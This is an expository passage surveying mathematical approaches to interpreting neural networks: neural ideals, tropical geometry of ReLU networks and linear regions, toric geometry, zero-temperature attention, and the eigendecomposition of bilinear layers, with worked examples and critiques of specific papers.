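Buchberger's procedure would add the polynomial 1 − x₁ − x₂ to the canonical form, because it is the S-polynomial of x₁x₂ and (1 − x₁)(1 − x₂). This polynomial is not a pseudo-monomial. Garcia and colleagues note that Gröbner bases of neural ideals often contain such polynomials, which express relationships that no single pseudo-monomial can.

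Yerrapati and colleagues describe the ideal as a complete algebraic description of how the network classifies. But 1 − x₁ − x₂ involves only the inputs and simply restates the definition of XOR, so it would appear for any network that computes XOR correctly. The ideal of all four codewords is more informative about the mechanism. On every one of them,

x₄ = x₁x₂ and x₃ = x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂,

which are the formulas for AND and OR over the field with two elements.

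### When the ideal determines the class

In their first theorem, Yerrapati and colleagues claim that a network assigns an input to class y exactly when every generator of the ideal for y is zero at the input's codeword. If the ideal is built from every input that the network assigns to y, its generators are zero at the codewords of those inputs by construction. The converse requires that no input from another class shares a codeword with any of them, which Yerrapati and colleagues assume in the proof without stating it.

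This assumption can easily fail. For example, a network might have one input t, one hidden neuron h = max(0, t) and two outputs, h and the constant 1, and choose the class with the larger output. The inputs 0.5 and 2 both turn on every neuron, including the outputs, so they have the same codeword even though the network assigns them to different classes. Any polynomial that vanishes at the codeword of one input therefore vanishes at the codeword of the other.

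The XOR network can't have this problem because each codeword includes the input. For networks whose inputs are not binary, Yerrapati and colleagues start the codeword at the first hidden layer, and they acknowledge that the ideal then no longer directly determines membership. They also group codewords by training label rather than by the network's prediction, so if the network mistakes a 3 for an 8, that image's codeword is still used to build the ideal for 3.

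In practice, training examples may rarely share codewords. In *Neural networks behave as hash encoders*, He, Lei and colleagues (2021) found that in a variety of trained networks, almost every linear region (a set of inputs on which a ReLU network is a single affine function) contained at most one training example, so nearly every example had its own codeword. This makes the theorem's assumption more plausible on the training set, but it also makes the ideal little more than a list of those codewords. A new image would probably have a codeword that isn't on the list, and the ideal would exclude it. He and colleagues did classify test data fairly well from codewords, but they used methods such as nearest neighbours, which only need a new codeword to be similar to a known one.

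### Whether the ideal settles down

The second theorem concerns how the ideal changes as a sample grows. Adding examples to a class can add codewords but not remove them, so there are never more strings to rule out, and the ideal either shrinks or stays the same. Because this setting has only finitely many ideals, the ideal of a steadily growing sample must eventually stop changing. Yerrapati and colleagues conclude that there is a number N₀ such that every sample of at least N₀ examples gives the final ideal.

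That doesn't follow. For the earlier neurons max(0, t − 1) and max(0, t − 2), the class of all inputs above 1 has codewords 10 and 11. A growing sample that starts with 1.5 and 3 contains both codewords from the second example onwards, so its ideal doesn't change after that. But a sample of a million inputs, all above 2, contains only the codeword 11. No value of N₀ works, because the ideal depends on which examples are in the sample, not just how many.

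If the class is a finite training set, the claim is true but nearly trivial, because N₀ can be the size of the whole set. If any codeword belongs to only one example, N₀ can't be smaller, because omitting that example changes the ideal. According to the findings of He and colleagues, sufficiently large networks usually have such codewords.

### Handwritten digits

Yerrapati and colleagues also trained a network on MNIST, a standard collection of small images of handwritten digits. The network has hidden layers of 64 and 16 ReLU neurons and ten outputs. They say that images of the same digit tend to have similar codewords, but they don't report how many codewords each digit has or how often two digits share one. They also don't show any generators of the digits' ideals.

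Their interpretations come from two analyses that do not require an ideal. For each hidden neuron, they compared the average of the training images that turn it on with the average of those that leave it off. They also examined the weights from the last hidden layer to the outputs, where, for instance, neuron 3 counts strongly in favour of the digit 3 and neuron 8 counts against it. Both analyses are reasonable, but the averages use the state of one neuron at a time, whereas a neural ideal is useful for describing how several neurons fire together.

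The network's size is a likely reason for the missing ideals. Eighty hidden neurons have about 10²⁴ possible codewords, almost all of which would count as missing because MNIST has only 60,000 training images. According to Garcia and colleagues, the best method they had in 2018 computed canonical forms efficiently for up to ten neurons. For nine neurons, computing a Gröbner basis took about three seconds on average, but close to ten hours for some codes. Yerrapati and colleagues leave large numbers of neurons to future work.

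Finding short relations would still be feasible. Only 12,640 pseudo-monomials involve two of the eighty neurons, and a computer could quickly test each against every training image. Longer relations soon become unreliable. If neurons were independent and on half the time, a particular combination of 13 neuron states would occur about once in 8,192 images, and MNIST has only about 6,000 training images of each digit. Many such combinations would be missing by chance, and each would appear in the ideal as a rule.

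### Recovering a formula from the weights

For some Boolean tasks, we can read what a network has learned directly from its weights. Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025), in *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, trained small networks on random formulas and tried to recover the formulas without looking at activations. In their main example, the formula divides 16 binary inputs into eight pairs and is true when both inputs in at least one pair are 1. The network had one hidden layer of 16 ReLU neurons and learned from 30,000 random examples.

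Suppose x₃ and x₁₁ form a pair. In the trained network, six hidden neurons with positive output weights had similar positive weights for both inputs and a negative bias. Each computes roughly max(0, x₃ + x₁₁ − b), which is largest when both inputs are 1. These neurons also serve other pairs, so a wrong combination such as x₃ and x₄ has positive weights in two of the six. Neurons with negative output weights help correct such errors. They tend to have weights of opposite sign for the two inputs of a pair, so they lower the output when one input is present without the other.

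In both kinds of neuron, the two weights of a pair have similar sizes, even when their signs differ. Adler and colleagues therefore took the absolute values of the first-layer weights and paired each input with the input whose column of weights correlated most closely with its own. They tried this on ten random formulas for each combination of network size and training-set size. When there was enough training data for the network to reach a low test error, the method almost always recovered the entire formula.

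This result is much stronger than the MNIST interpretations because there was a correct answer to compare it with. However, the method had the advantage of assuming that the formula consists of pairs joined by AND. A network can also learn an equivalent formula in a different form. When Adler and colleagues trained one on an AND of ORs, its weights implemented the negation of an OR of ANDs.

A neural ideal could easily miss the structure that this method finds. Let h be the on–off state of one of the six neurons for x₃ and x₁₁. The relation x₃x₁₁(1 − h) is in the ideal only if the neuron is on whenever both inputs are 1. Other active inputs with negative weights can keep the neuron off, and a single exception removes the relation from the ideal. The network can tolerate the exception because the other five neurons carry the same information.

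Adler and colleagues also trained networks with 128 inputs and 128 hidden neurons to decide whether the input contained four consecutive 1s. For each position where such a run could start, they grouped the hidden neurons that had positive output weights and four consecutive positive input weights starting there, about 13 neurons on average. Their rule reported a run at a position when every neuron in its group had an activation above a numerical threshold. Over 50 trained networks, this rule identified the exact set of positions for 82.63 per cent of test inputs, although the networks had learned only to answer yes or no. On the yes-or-no question, it did worse than the networks, missing 7.66 per cent of the positive cases compared with their 1.65 per cent. Because it applies a threshold, the rule uses the activation magnitudes that a codeword discards.

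Most of these networks receive each Boolean variable as a separate input, which makes the columns of the first weight matrix easy to compare. When Adler and colleagues used a fixed matrix to mix the inputs before passing them to the network, the trained weights looked random, and the pattern reappeared only after they multiplied the weights by that matrix. Language models also mix their inputs before the first such layer, and their later layers receive features that nobody has labelled. Adler and colleagues propose working through a deep network one layer at a time, but they don't yet have a way past the first nonlinear layer.

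## ReLU networks as piecewise-linear functions

In a ReLU network, all inputs that share a codeword, meaning that they activate the same neurons, pass through the same affine function. The codeword and the weights together determine this function. Tropical geometry can exactly describe these functions and the polyhedra on which they apply.

### Two tropical polynomials

Tropical arithmetic replaces addition with the maximum and multiplication with addition. The monomial 3x²y becomes 3 + 2x + y, so its exponents become slopes. A tropical polynomial is the maximum of finitely many such affine functions. *From Universal Approximation Theorem to Tropical Geometry of Multi-Layer Perceptrons* (Chu and Kuo, 2025) gives the standard definitions.

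Take a network with two inputs, three hidden neurons and output weights 1, 1 and −1:

f(x, y) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(y) − ReLU(x + y − 1).

A maximum of affine functions is always convex, and f is not. Along the line x = y it is 0, then rises to 1, then stays flat. One tropical polynomial therefore can't equal f, but two can. Grouping the neurons by the sign of their output weights gives

U = max(0, x) + max(0, y) = max(0, x, y, x + y),
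V = max(0, x + y − 1),

and f = U − V. Ordinary subtraction is tropical division, so mathematicians call f a tropical rational function.

Zhang, Naitzat and Lim proved in 2018 that this works at any depth, and Joyce and Verschelde (2025), in *Computing Linear Regions in Neural Networks with Skip Connections*, build on their recurrence. Suppose a layer's activations are already written as F − G, where every coordinate of F and G is a tropical polynomial. The next layer has weight matrix A and added vector b. Split A into A₊ − A₋, where both parts have only non-negative entries. The weighted sums are then

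A(F − G) + b = (A₊F + A₋G + b) − (A₊G + A₋F).

Call the first bracket H and the second G′. Applying ReLU gives

max(H − G′, 0) = max(H, G′) − G′,

which is again a difference of two tropical polynomials, because sums, non-negative multiples and maxima of tropical polynomials are tropical polynomials. The recurrence starts from F = (x, y) and G = 0. The original theorem assumes integer weights, since polynomials have integer exponents, but many authors simply allow real slopes.

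The decomposition is not unique. We can add max(x, y) to both U and V without changing f, so a property of U or V alone may not be a property of the network.

### What the Newton polytope records

The Newton polytope of a tropical polynomial is the convex hull of its exponent vectors. U has exponent vectors (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), so its Newton polytope is a square. V has exponent vectors (0, 0) and (1, 1), so its Newton polytope is the segment joining them.

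Each corner of the square is the slope of U on one quadrant of the plane. Each edge corresponds to the half-line where two quadrants meet, and is perpendicular to it. The edge from (0, 0) to (1, 0), for example, corresponds to the lower half of the line x = 0, where the largest term of U changes from 0 to x. The segment likewise corresponds to the line x + y = 1, where V bends.

The lines x = 0, y = 0 and x + y = 1 divide the plane into seven regions. The signs in the table show whether x, y and x + y − 1 are positive, and so whether each neuron is on.

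| Signs | Largest term of U | Largest term of V | f |
|---|---|---|---|
| + + − | x + y | 0 | x + y |
| + + + | x + y | x + y − 1 | 1 |
| + − − | x | 0 | x |
| + − + | x | x + y − 1 | 1 − y |
| − + − | y | 0 | y |
| − + + | y | x + y − 1 | 1 − x |
| − − − | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The eighth pattern, − − +, never occurs because two negative numbers can't add up to more than 1, so the neural ideal contains the polynomial (1 − x₁)(1 − x₂)x₃. The same fact appears in the tropical product of U and V, which is the ordinary sum U + V. This product has eight monomials, one for each pattern. The monomial for − − + is x + y − 1, which is never the largest because x + y is always greater.

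The Newton polygon of U + V is a hexagon, the Minkowski sum of the square and the segment (the set of all sums of a point from one and a point from the other). Its six corners are the slopes of U + V on the six unbounded regions. On the remaining region, the bounded triangle + + −, the slope is (1, 1), which lies inside the hexagon.

A Newton polytope depends on the slopes of the linear terms but not on their constants. If we change the constant −1 in the third neuron to 0, all three lines pass through the origin and the triangle shrinks to a point. Only six regions remain, but both Newton polygons are unchanged. To include the constants, we lift each exponent vector to a height equal to its constant, take the upper surface of the convex hull, and project its faces back down. This subdivides the polytope, and each region of the tropical polynomial corresponds to a corner of the subdivision.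 For U + V, the point (1, 1) is a corner when the constant is −1 but not when it is 0.

### Bent boundaries

Each neuron in the first layer switches on across a straight line or, with more inputs, a hyperplane. In later layers the boundary can bend. Suppose a second layer has one neuron, g = ReLU(f − ½), which switches on where f = ½. From the table, this boundary comes in from the left along y = ½, turns at x = 0 to follow x + y = ½, and turns again at y = 0 to run down x = ½. It bends wherever it crosses a first-layer boundary, because f changes slope there.

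Gaines and Bi (2026), in *Characterizing the Discrete Geometry of ReLU Networks*, follow earlier work in calling such a boundary a bent hyperplane. In one of their examples, the boundaries of three first-layer neurons again form a triangle, and the boundary of a second-layer neuron forms a closed ring of six segments around it. A bent hyperplane can also consist of several disconnected pieces.

In the recurrence, the boundary of a later neuron is the set where H = G′, so it is part of the set where the new polynomial max(H, G′) bends. Chu and Kuo instead say that such a boundary lies within the sets where the two original polynomials bend. This fails in the example, where the boundary f = ½ runs through the interiors of three regions and crosses the lines where U and V bend rather than lying along them.

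To label the pieces, Gaines and Bi give each input a sign sequence with one entry per neuron. The entry is + if the neuron's weighted sum is positive, − if it is negative, and 0 if the input lies on the neuron's boundary. At the point (0, ½), the three first-layer neurons and g have the signs 0, +, − and 0. In two dimensions, a point with two zeros, such as this one, is a corner, a point with one zero lies on a face between two regions, and a point with no zeros lies inside a region. For generic weights, each sequence labels at most one piece, and the sequences of neighbouring regions differ in exactly one sign.

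The neuron g cuts three of the seven regions in two, so there are now ten sign sequences without zeros. But g is zero on four of those regions, and its output has only seven distinct affine pieces. A more extreme case is ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), which has two on–off patterns but equals x everywhere. *A Computational Tropical Geometry Framework for Neural Networks* (2024) gives an exact algorithm that works from the tropical expression and returns each linear region as a union of polyhedra. Gaines and Bi count one region per sign sequence, and "region" has that meaning in their results below.

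### Finding the regions

The simplest exact method starts from any input and explores outwards. Gaines and Bi run the input through the network to get its sign sequence. With the signs fixed, every neuron's weighted sum is an affine function of the input, so each neuron contributes one linear inequality, and these inequalities together define the region. Some of them are redundant. To test whether an inequality forms a face, the algorithm relaxes it by a small fixed amount, keeps the others, and solves a linear program that maximises in the direction of that inequality. If the solution violates the original inequality, then the inequality forms a face, and flipping that neuron's sign gives the region on the other side. New regions join a queue, and the search ends when the queue is empty.

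The search starts in the triangle of the one-layer example, where the inequalities are x ≥ 0, y ≥ 0 and x + y ≤ 1. Relaxing the last one to x + y ≤ 2 raises the maximum of x + y from 1 to 2, so the triangle has a neighbour across that face, with pattern + + +. In the region − − −, relaxing x + y ≤ 1 changes nothing, because x and y are both at most 0 and their sum can't exceed 0. The algorithm therefore never visits − − +. The whole search solves 21 linear programs, three for each region. Eighteen find a face, and the other three are the attempts to step into the impossible pattern − − +.

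Joyce and Verschelde start from an activation pattern, a choice of sign for every neuron, rather than from an input. They use the recurrence to write the inequalities for that pattern, and these may have no solution. Trying every pattern would take 2ⁿ attempts for n neurons, so they organise the search as a tree. They also propose storing the affine function of each region, so that later inputs from the same region need only one matrix multiplication.

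Their method covers skip connections, which add the activations of earlier layers to the input of a later one. Most deep image classifiers and language models have them. The algebra hardly changes, because

(F₁ − G₁) + (F₂ − G₂) = (F₁ + F₂) − (G₁ + G₂),

and the recurrence can continue from these sums.

When a full search takes too much computation, we can examine only the regions that contain data. We run an input through the network to see which neurons are on, then use the recurrence to find the largest term of each tropical polynomial at that input. For (2, 2), all three neurons of f are on, and the terms are x + y in U and x + y − 1 in V. Their equal slopes cancel, so the network's output in this region is the constant 1. The output alone would not show that the neurons respond to the input. Another choice of U and V would have given different terms. In 2021, Trimmel, Petzka and Sminchisescu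 developed TropEx, an algorithm that starts from data to extract linear terms from trained networks.

Sampling of this kind gives no information about regions without data. It also does little to compress the network if almost every training example has a region to itself, as He and colleagues found. *A Tropical Approach to Neural Networks with Piecewise Linear Activations* (Charisopoulos and Maragos, 2018) gives a sampling algorithm that estimates the number of regions for a single layer without linear programs, but does not describe the regions themselves.

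### How the regions fit together

Gaines and Bi treat the regions as a graph, with an edge between any two that share a face. They prove that in a fully connected ReLU network with d inputs and generic weights, the average number of neighbours is at most 2d, whatever the width and depth. This is the number of neighbours a cube has in a d-dimensional grid.

In the one-layer example, the triangle and the three regions that share an edge with it have three neighbours each, and the other three regions have two. The average number of neighbours is 18/7, or about 2.57, which is below the bound of 4.

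The proof adds one neuron at a time. Every face separates two regions, so the average number of neighbours is twice the number of faces divided by the number of regions. It is therefore enough to show that there are at most d faces per region. When we add g to the example, its boundary has three pieces, and each piece cuts one region in two, giving three new regions. The three pieces are new faces, and the boundary also cuts two old faces in two, so there are five more faces. The regions go from seven to ten and the faces from nine to fourteen, so the average number of neighbours rises to 2.8. In general, the new boundary is a complex of the same kind in one dimension fewer, and applying the theorem to it shows that there are at most d new faces per new region.

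Their other main result bounds the diameter of the graph, which is the largest number of faces that a shortest path between two regions crosses. With ℓ hidden layers of at most m neurons each, the diameter is at most (m + 1)^ℓ. For f the bound is 4 and the true diameter is 3. The bound does not depend on the input dimension, even though the number of regions grows exponentially with that dimension.

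Gaines and Bi enumerated every region of small networks trained to separate three clusters of synthetic points. With 16 neurons per layer they obtained these averages:

| Inputs | Hidden layers | Regions | Average neighbours | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 2,517 | 7.32 | 8 |
| 4 | 4 | 624,000 | 7.85 | 8 |
| 5 | 1 | 6,885 | 9.02 | 10 |
| 5 | 4 | 5.03 million | 9.80 | 10 |

The averages are close to their bound, but the diameters are far below theirs. For the four-layer networks, Gaines and Bi estimate diameters of about 76 with four inputs and 71 with five, against a bound of 17⁴, or 83,521. These estimates are midpoints between computed upper and lower limits, and they seem too high. For a single layer of four neurons with four inputs, Gaines and Bi report 5.5, but the true diameter is 4, because all sixteen on–off patterns occur in such a network and crossing from any pattern to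 its opposite takes exactly four steps.

They also trained networks on real data: California house prices, MNIST digits and CIFAR-10 images. The housing network, which has eight inputs, was the only one they analysed from its actual inputs.

The MNIST analysis treated the last three layers, with eight neurons each, as a function of a five-dimensional hidden layer, and the CIFAR-10 analysis treated two layers of 64 neurons as a function of a ten-dimensional one. The MNIST search for linear regions finished. The other two searches were stopped after eight million regions, and any missing regions that contained one of 10,000 sampled training examples were then added.

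In all three networks, regions that contain training data tend to have more neighbours than average, often more than 2d. Gaines and Bi say that the cause needs further investigation. Region size could explain the pattern without any effect of learning, since an example is more likely to fall in a large region, and large regions may have more faces. Repeating the count with random inputs would help to distinguish the effect of learning from that of region size. In addition, the comparison group for housing and CIFAR-10 is a set of regions near the starting point rather than a random sample.

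Gaines and Bi also found that regions with data were unbounded more often than regions in general in the two classifiers, but less often in the housing network, which predicts a number. They suggest that a classifier concentrates its boundaries between the classes, which leaves much of the data in the outer regions.

### Regions as units of explanation

Engineers use linear regions to verify networks, detect unfamiliar or manipulated inputs, and predict where a network will make errors. These uses require the regions to be exact or informative, but individual regions need not mean anything.

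*Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (Black, Sharkey and colleagues, 2022) proposes that the basic unit of meaning in a network is a group of nearby polytopes on which the later layers apply similar affine functions. In a ReLU network, scaling up a layer's activations turns some later neurons on and others off, so it can change the concept they represent as well as its strength. When Black and colleagues scaled up the activations for a picture of a cougar, the image classifier InceptionV1 labelled it a cheetah. This is evidence against the assumption, common among interpretability researchers, that a concept corresponds to a direction in a layer's activations and that moving further in that direction only makes the concept stronger.

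They tested this on InceptionV1 and the language model GPT-2. GPT-2 has no exact polytopes because it uses a smooth relative of ReLU, so they recorded only whether each neuron was above a threshold. Clusters of these on–off codes usually had a single recognisable meaning, but so did clusters of the raw activations and most of the directions they found with a standard decomposition of GPT-2's activations. The experiment therefore gives little reason to prefer polytopes to directions.

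A second test measured how densely boundaries are packed between the activations of two images, by counting the neurons that differed between the images' codes and dividing by the distance between the activations. The density was slightly higher for images of different classes than for images of the same class, and the difference was more robust in later layers. In a third test, Black and colleagues expected a direction to change its meaning where boundaries are dense. They found a dense shell of boundaries near the origin, but many changes of class occurred further out, where boundaries are sparse.

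Single regions are hard to treat as meaningful because neighbouring regions are nearly the same. Crossing a face switches one neuron, so the affine functions on the two sides differ only by that neuron's contribution. In f, crossing x = 0 adds or removes the term x, which is a large change because f has only three neurons. In a layer of thousands, the change would usually be small. Black and colleagues accept this, which is why they work with groups of regions. But a clustering algorithm then sets the boundaries between groups, and the exact faces have little influence on them.

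*On Polytopes*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, takes the objection further and calls the exact shapes of the regions "a geometric form of noise". Its main example is a sine curve approximated by straight segments between randomly chosen points. The lengths of the segments reflect the random choice of points rather than the sine. Averages over many segments are more informative, because a good approximation needs more segments where the curve bends sharply. On this account, the density of regions roughly measures curvature, and the individual regions are an accident of how the network approximates a smoother function.

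The essay interprets two positive results this way. In one, researchers found that boundaries are dense around the training examples early in training, and later become sparse there and dense between the classes. In the other, Balestriero and colleagues used statistics of neurons' signs in a language model to separate toxic from harmless text. Neither result depends on the shape of any particular region. The small difference in density that Black and colleagues measured between classes also fits the curvature account, since a classifier's output changes most rapidly between classes.

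According to the essay, no algorithm can enumerate all the regions quickly. A layer that applies ReLU separately to each of d inputs already has 2ᵈ regions, which is about 10²³⁶ for the 784 pixels of an MNIST image.

Several commenters defended tropical geometry. One suggested recording how much the slope changes at each wall as well as where the walls are. This would answer part of the objection, because walls where the slope barely changes would count for little. Black and colleagues say they are unsure whether polytopes are worth the extra complexity. In the comments on *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens*, they add that the approach matters only for behaviour that a perfectly linear model can't explain.

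### Slope changes and toric geometry

*Toric Geometry of ReLU Neural Networks* (Fu, 2025) uses existing tools from algebraic geometry to record how a network's slope changes between linear regions. It considers networks with rational weights and no bias terms, whose regions are all cones with their tips at the origin. A toric variety is an algebraic variety built from such a collection of cones. The network's function corresponds to a divisor on this variety, which is a formal combination of subvarieties of one dimension lower. Certain intersection numbers of the divisor measure how much the function bends at each wall between regions.

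These numbers determine what a single hidden layer can compute. In a one-layer network, each neuron bends the function by the same amount everywhere along a whole hyperplane. Fu also proves the converse. If we extend every wall to a full hyperplane and the bend is constant along each one, one hidden layer is enough to compute the function.

The function max(0, x, y) fails this test. It bends along three half-lines that meet at the origin. On the line y = 0, it changes from 0 to y when x is negative, but when x is positive it equals x on both sides and doesn't bend at all. One hidden layer without constants therefore can't compute it. Two can, by first computing max(x, y) as

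ReLU(y) − ReLU(−y) + ReLU(x − y)

and then applying ReLU to the result.

For a convex function, a polytope attached to the divisor is the Newton polytope up to sign. The toric construction also gives polytopes for non-convex functions, which have no single Newton polytope. Fu proves theorems about which functions an architecture can compute and leaves algorithms for computing these objects to future work.

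### Attention at zero temperature

Attention is not piecewise linear, so none of the above applies to a transformer directly. For each position in a text, an attention head scores key vectors k₁, …, k_N by their dot products with a query vector q. It uses the softmax function to convert these scores into positive weights that add up to 1, then outputs the weighted average of N value vectors. A temperature parameter controls how evenly the weights are spread. As it approaches zero, all the weight goes to the key with the highest score.

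Su and Liu (2026) study this limit in *Geometric Capacity of Transformers*. With the keys fixed, the highest score is max(q·k₁, …, q·k_N), a tropical polynomial in q whose Newton polytope is the convex hull of the keys. Three keys at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1) give max(0, x, y) and divide the plane of queries into three regions. A fourth key at (¼, ¼), inside the triangle of the other three, would never outscore all three. Su and Liu prove that the regions form a power diagram, a division of space by nearest point in which each point has a weight that enlarges or shrinks its region. If all the keys have the same length, the weights are equal and the highest-scoring key is the one nearest the query.

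With several heads, each region is the intersection of one region from each head, and the corresponding polytope is the Minkowski sum of the heads' polytopes. For H heads, N keys and vectors of dimension d, Su and Liu show that this polytope has at most N^H corners when H is less than d. With 512 keys, one head's polytope has at most 512 corners, and the bound for eight heads is 512⁸, or about 5 × 10²¹. A trained transformer may never come close to this bound. For L layers, they prove that the largest possible number of regions grows as N to the power L·min(H, d − 1).

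The theorems describe a simplified transformer in which the keys stay fixed while one query varies. In a real transformer both depend on the text, which generally makes the boundaries quadratic instead of flat. The model omits the normalisation steps that rescale activations between layers, because these are not piecewise linear. It also requires artificial values that change with the temperature. With ordinary values, attention at zero temperature returns the value of the highest-scoring key, so the output is constant on each region and jumps at the boundaries. At ordinary temperatures the same key scores highest, and Su and Liu prove that the error of the zero-temperature description shrinks exponentially with distance from the boundaries.

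In *The Geometry of Thought*, Alpay and Senturk (2026) wrongly claim that at zero temperature an attention layer outputs the maximum of score plus value over all keys. Stacked layers would then carry out a well-known algorithm for finding the best path through a graph, which they offer as an explanation of step-by-step reasoning. But if two keys have scores 1 and 0 and values 0 and 5, attention selects the first key and outputs 0, while the formula gives 5. The key with the highest score need not have the highest sum of score and value, so the path-finding result does not follow. Alpay and Senturk also test no trained model, and they leave open how close practical transformers come to zero-temperature attention.

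## Quadratic forms in the weights of bilinear layers

A bilinear layer has no activation function. It multiplies two linear maps of the input together, so each output is a single polynomial of degree two over the whole input space. We can calculate this polynomial from the weights without running the network on any data. A ReLU network, by contrast, divides its input space into linear regions, each with its own affine function, and there can be too many regions to examine.

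### From weights to a symmetric matrix

A bilinear layer has two weight matrices, W and V, and computes

g(x) = (Wx) ⊙ (Vx),

where ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. If w and v are the rows of W and V that belong to one hidden neuron, the neuron's activation is

(w·x)(v·x) = xᵀ(wvᵀ)x.

The entry of wvᵀ in row i and column j is wᵢvⱼ, the coefficient of xᵢxⱼ. An expression of the form xᵀMx is a quadratic form. Since xᵢxⱼ = xⱼxᵢ, only the sum Mᵢⱼ + Mⱼᵢ affects the result. We can therefore replace M with B = ½(M + Mᵀ), the only symmetric matrix that gives the same function.

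A third matrix usually combines the hidden neurons into the layer's outputs. Any output, or weighted combination of outputs, is then also a quadratic form xᵀBx, where B is the corresponding weighted sum of the neurons' symmetric matrices. Stacking the matrices of all the outputs gives a third-order tensor, an array with one index for the output and two for the inputs. If the layer adds constants, we append a 1 to the input, and products with this 1 supply the linear and constant terms.

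The smallest interesting case has two inputs, x and y, and one hidden neuron with weights w = (1, 0) and v = (0, 1), so the neuron's activation is xy. The matrix wvᵀ has rows (0, 1) and (0, 0), and its symmetric part B has rows (0, ½) and (½, 0). Multiplying B by (1, 1) gives (½, ½), and multiplying it by (1, −1) gives (−½, ½), so (1, 1) and (1, −1) are eigenvectors of B with eigenvalues ½ and −½.

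By the spectral theorem, every real symmetric matrix has a full set of perpendicular eigenvectors e₁, e₂, … of length 1, with real eigenvalues λ₁, λ₂, …, and

xᵀBx = λ₁(e₁·x)² + λ₂(e₂·x)² + …

For the product this becomes

xy = ((x + y)² − (x − y)²)/4,

which is the network of two squaring neurons from the first section.

A positive eigenvalue means that inputs along its eigenvector raise the output, and a negative one means that they lower it. Among all inputs of length 1, the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue gives the largest output, which equals that eigenvalue. No term mixes two eigenvectors, so their contributions add up. Because each term is squared, x and −x have the same effect. If an eigenvector has positive and negative parts, an input that overlaps only one of them produces a large term, but an input that overlaps both produces a small one because the parts cancel.

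### Digits and clothing

Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024) ran the founding experiments in *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability* (an MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is a feedforward network). They trained image classifiers with one bilinear layer on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a similar collection of small pictures of clothing. For each class, they computed the matrix B and displayed its eigenvectors as images.

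Only a small fraction of the eigenvalues were far from zero. For the digit 5, the eigenvectors with the two largest positive eigenvalues matched the horizontal top stroke in two positions, and the next two matched the bottom curve. Eigenvectors with negative eigenvalues matched features that counted against a 5, such as an upward curve at the top right. For clothing, the eigenvectors matched edges, such as the gap between trouser legs.

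In an earlier workshop paper, *Weight-based Decomposition*, Pearce, Dooms and Rigg (2024) kept ten of the 300 eigenvectors for each digit and lost less than 1 per cent of the accuracy. When they retrained a network from a new random start, the top eigenvectors stayed similar, with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to 0.9 between the two versions, where 1 means the same direction.

Training strongly affects how legible the eigenvectors are. When networks were trained without any measure against overfitting, their eigenvectors had large values at pixels near the edge of the image, which few digits reach. Adding random noise to the training images removed these large values. In the workshop experiments, noise raised accuracy from 98.05 to 98.34 per cent. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, gave smoother eigenvectors but lowered accuracy. With both measures, accuracy was the same as with neither,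 so two networks can be equally accurate even when only one has eigenvectors that a person can read.

Weight decay pushes small eigenvalues towards zero, so some of the low-rank structure comes from the training method rather than from the digits. Pearce and colleagues say in their main text that noise also lowers the rank, but in their appendix measurements noise increases the number of important eigenvectors.

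In one test, Pearce and colleagues trained a bilinear network on a task whose labelling rule was already known. The task came from a 2023 challenge in which Stephen Casper asked researchers to work out how he had labelled the training images of an MNIST network. He had labelled an image "true" if it resembled either a particular picture of a 1 or its negative. Pearce and colleagues found one large positive eigenvalue, whose eigenvector matched the target picture. The rule suits a bilinear layer unusually well, because a squared term can respond to both a picture and its negative. Earlier solvers had needed the dataset and a hint, but they had the harder problem of analysing Casper's original network, to which the eigenvector method doesn't apply.

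Pearce and colleagues also used the eigenvectors to make the digit classifier fail. They built a mask, a fixed pattern to add to every image, that would push the network towards answering 3. The eigenvector for 3 would be a poor mask because it overlaps with eigenvectors for other digits. They therefore calculated a pattern whose dot product is 1 with that eigenvector and 0 with the others in a set of ten. For the two vectors (1, 0) and (1, 1), for example, the pattern for the first is (1, −1).

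The masks reduced accuracy far more than the same masks with their pixels shuffled, and many of the wrong answers were 3. For a network trained without noise, a mask confined to the rarely used outer pixels was enough. These results are better evidence than the pictures because they show that the eigenvectors affect the network's answers.

### Negation in a small language model

The outputs of a layer inside a language model don't come with labels such as "3" or "trousers". To find meaningful output directions, Pearce and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders, separate networks that learn to write each activation vector as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large dictionary. They acknowledge that the analysis therefore depends on data as well as weights.

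In one study, bilinear layers replaced the usual feedforward layers in a six-layer transformer with 33 million parameters, trained on simple children's stories. One output feature was active on words such as "not" and "never" and made words such as "good" and "nice" more likely to follow. In the matrix for this feature, the largest entries paired negation features with features that promote words such as "bad". Neither kind interacted much with itself, so the output feature was strongly active only when both kinds were present, just as xy is nonzero only when both x and y are.

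Two eigenvalues stood out, 0.62 and −0.66. They are nearly equal and opposite, like the eigenvalues ±½ of the quadratic form xy. On its own, a feature for negative sentiment activates both eigenvectors about equally, so the two terms cancel. When a negation is also present, the positive term dominates. These two terms alone had a correlation of 0.66 with the output feature's activation, and 0.76 at large activations.

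Pearce and colleagues say they cherry-picked this example. To see how typical it was, they examined many features in this model and in two larger ones, with 162 and 335 million parameters. With one eigenvector per feature, the average correlation was about 0.65, and with two, most features exceeded 0.75. They calculated these correlations only on inputs that activated the feature, and a correlation of 0.75 accounts for only about 56 per cent of the variance.

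The result also depends on how long the autoencoder is trained. Training one for 16 times longer raised the average correlation for two-eigenvector approximations from 0.17 to 0.59, but reduced the error in reconstructing activations only from 0.17 to 0.15. An autoencoder can therefore seem almost fully trained by reconstruction error, the usual measure, while two eigenvectors still approximate its features badly.

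### Stacked layers

A second bilinear layer multiplies the quadratic forms of the first, so the degree doubles with each layer and a single symmetric matrix can no longer describe an output. Pearce, Dooms and Rigg worked backwards through a two-layer MNIST network, treating each eigenvector of the second layer as an output direction of the first. For most digits, the second layer had one prominent positive eigenvalue and one prominent negative one, which kept the result readable. But each digit has 300 eigenvectors in the second layer, and each of those has 300 in the first, for a total of 90,000. This number grows exponentially with depth, and they acknowledge in their workshop paper that the method is unlikely to be useful for very large models.

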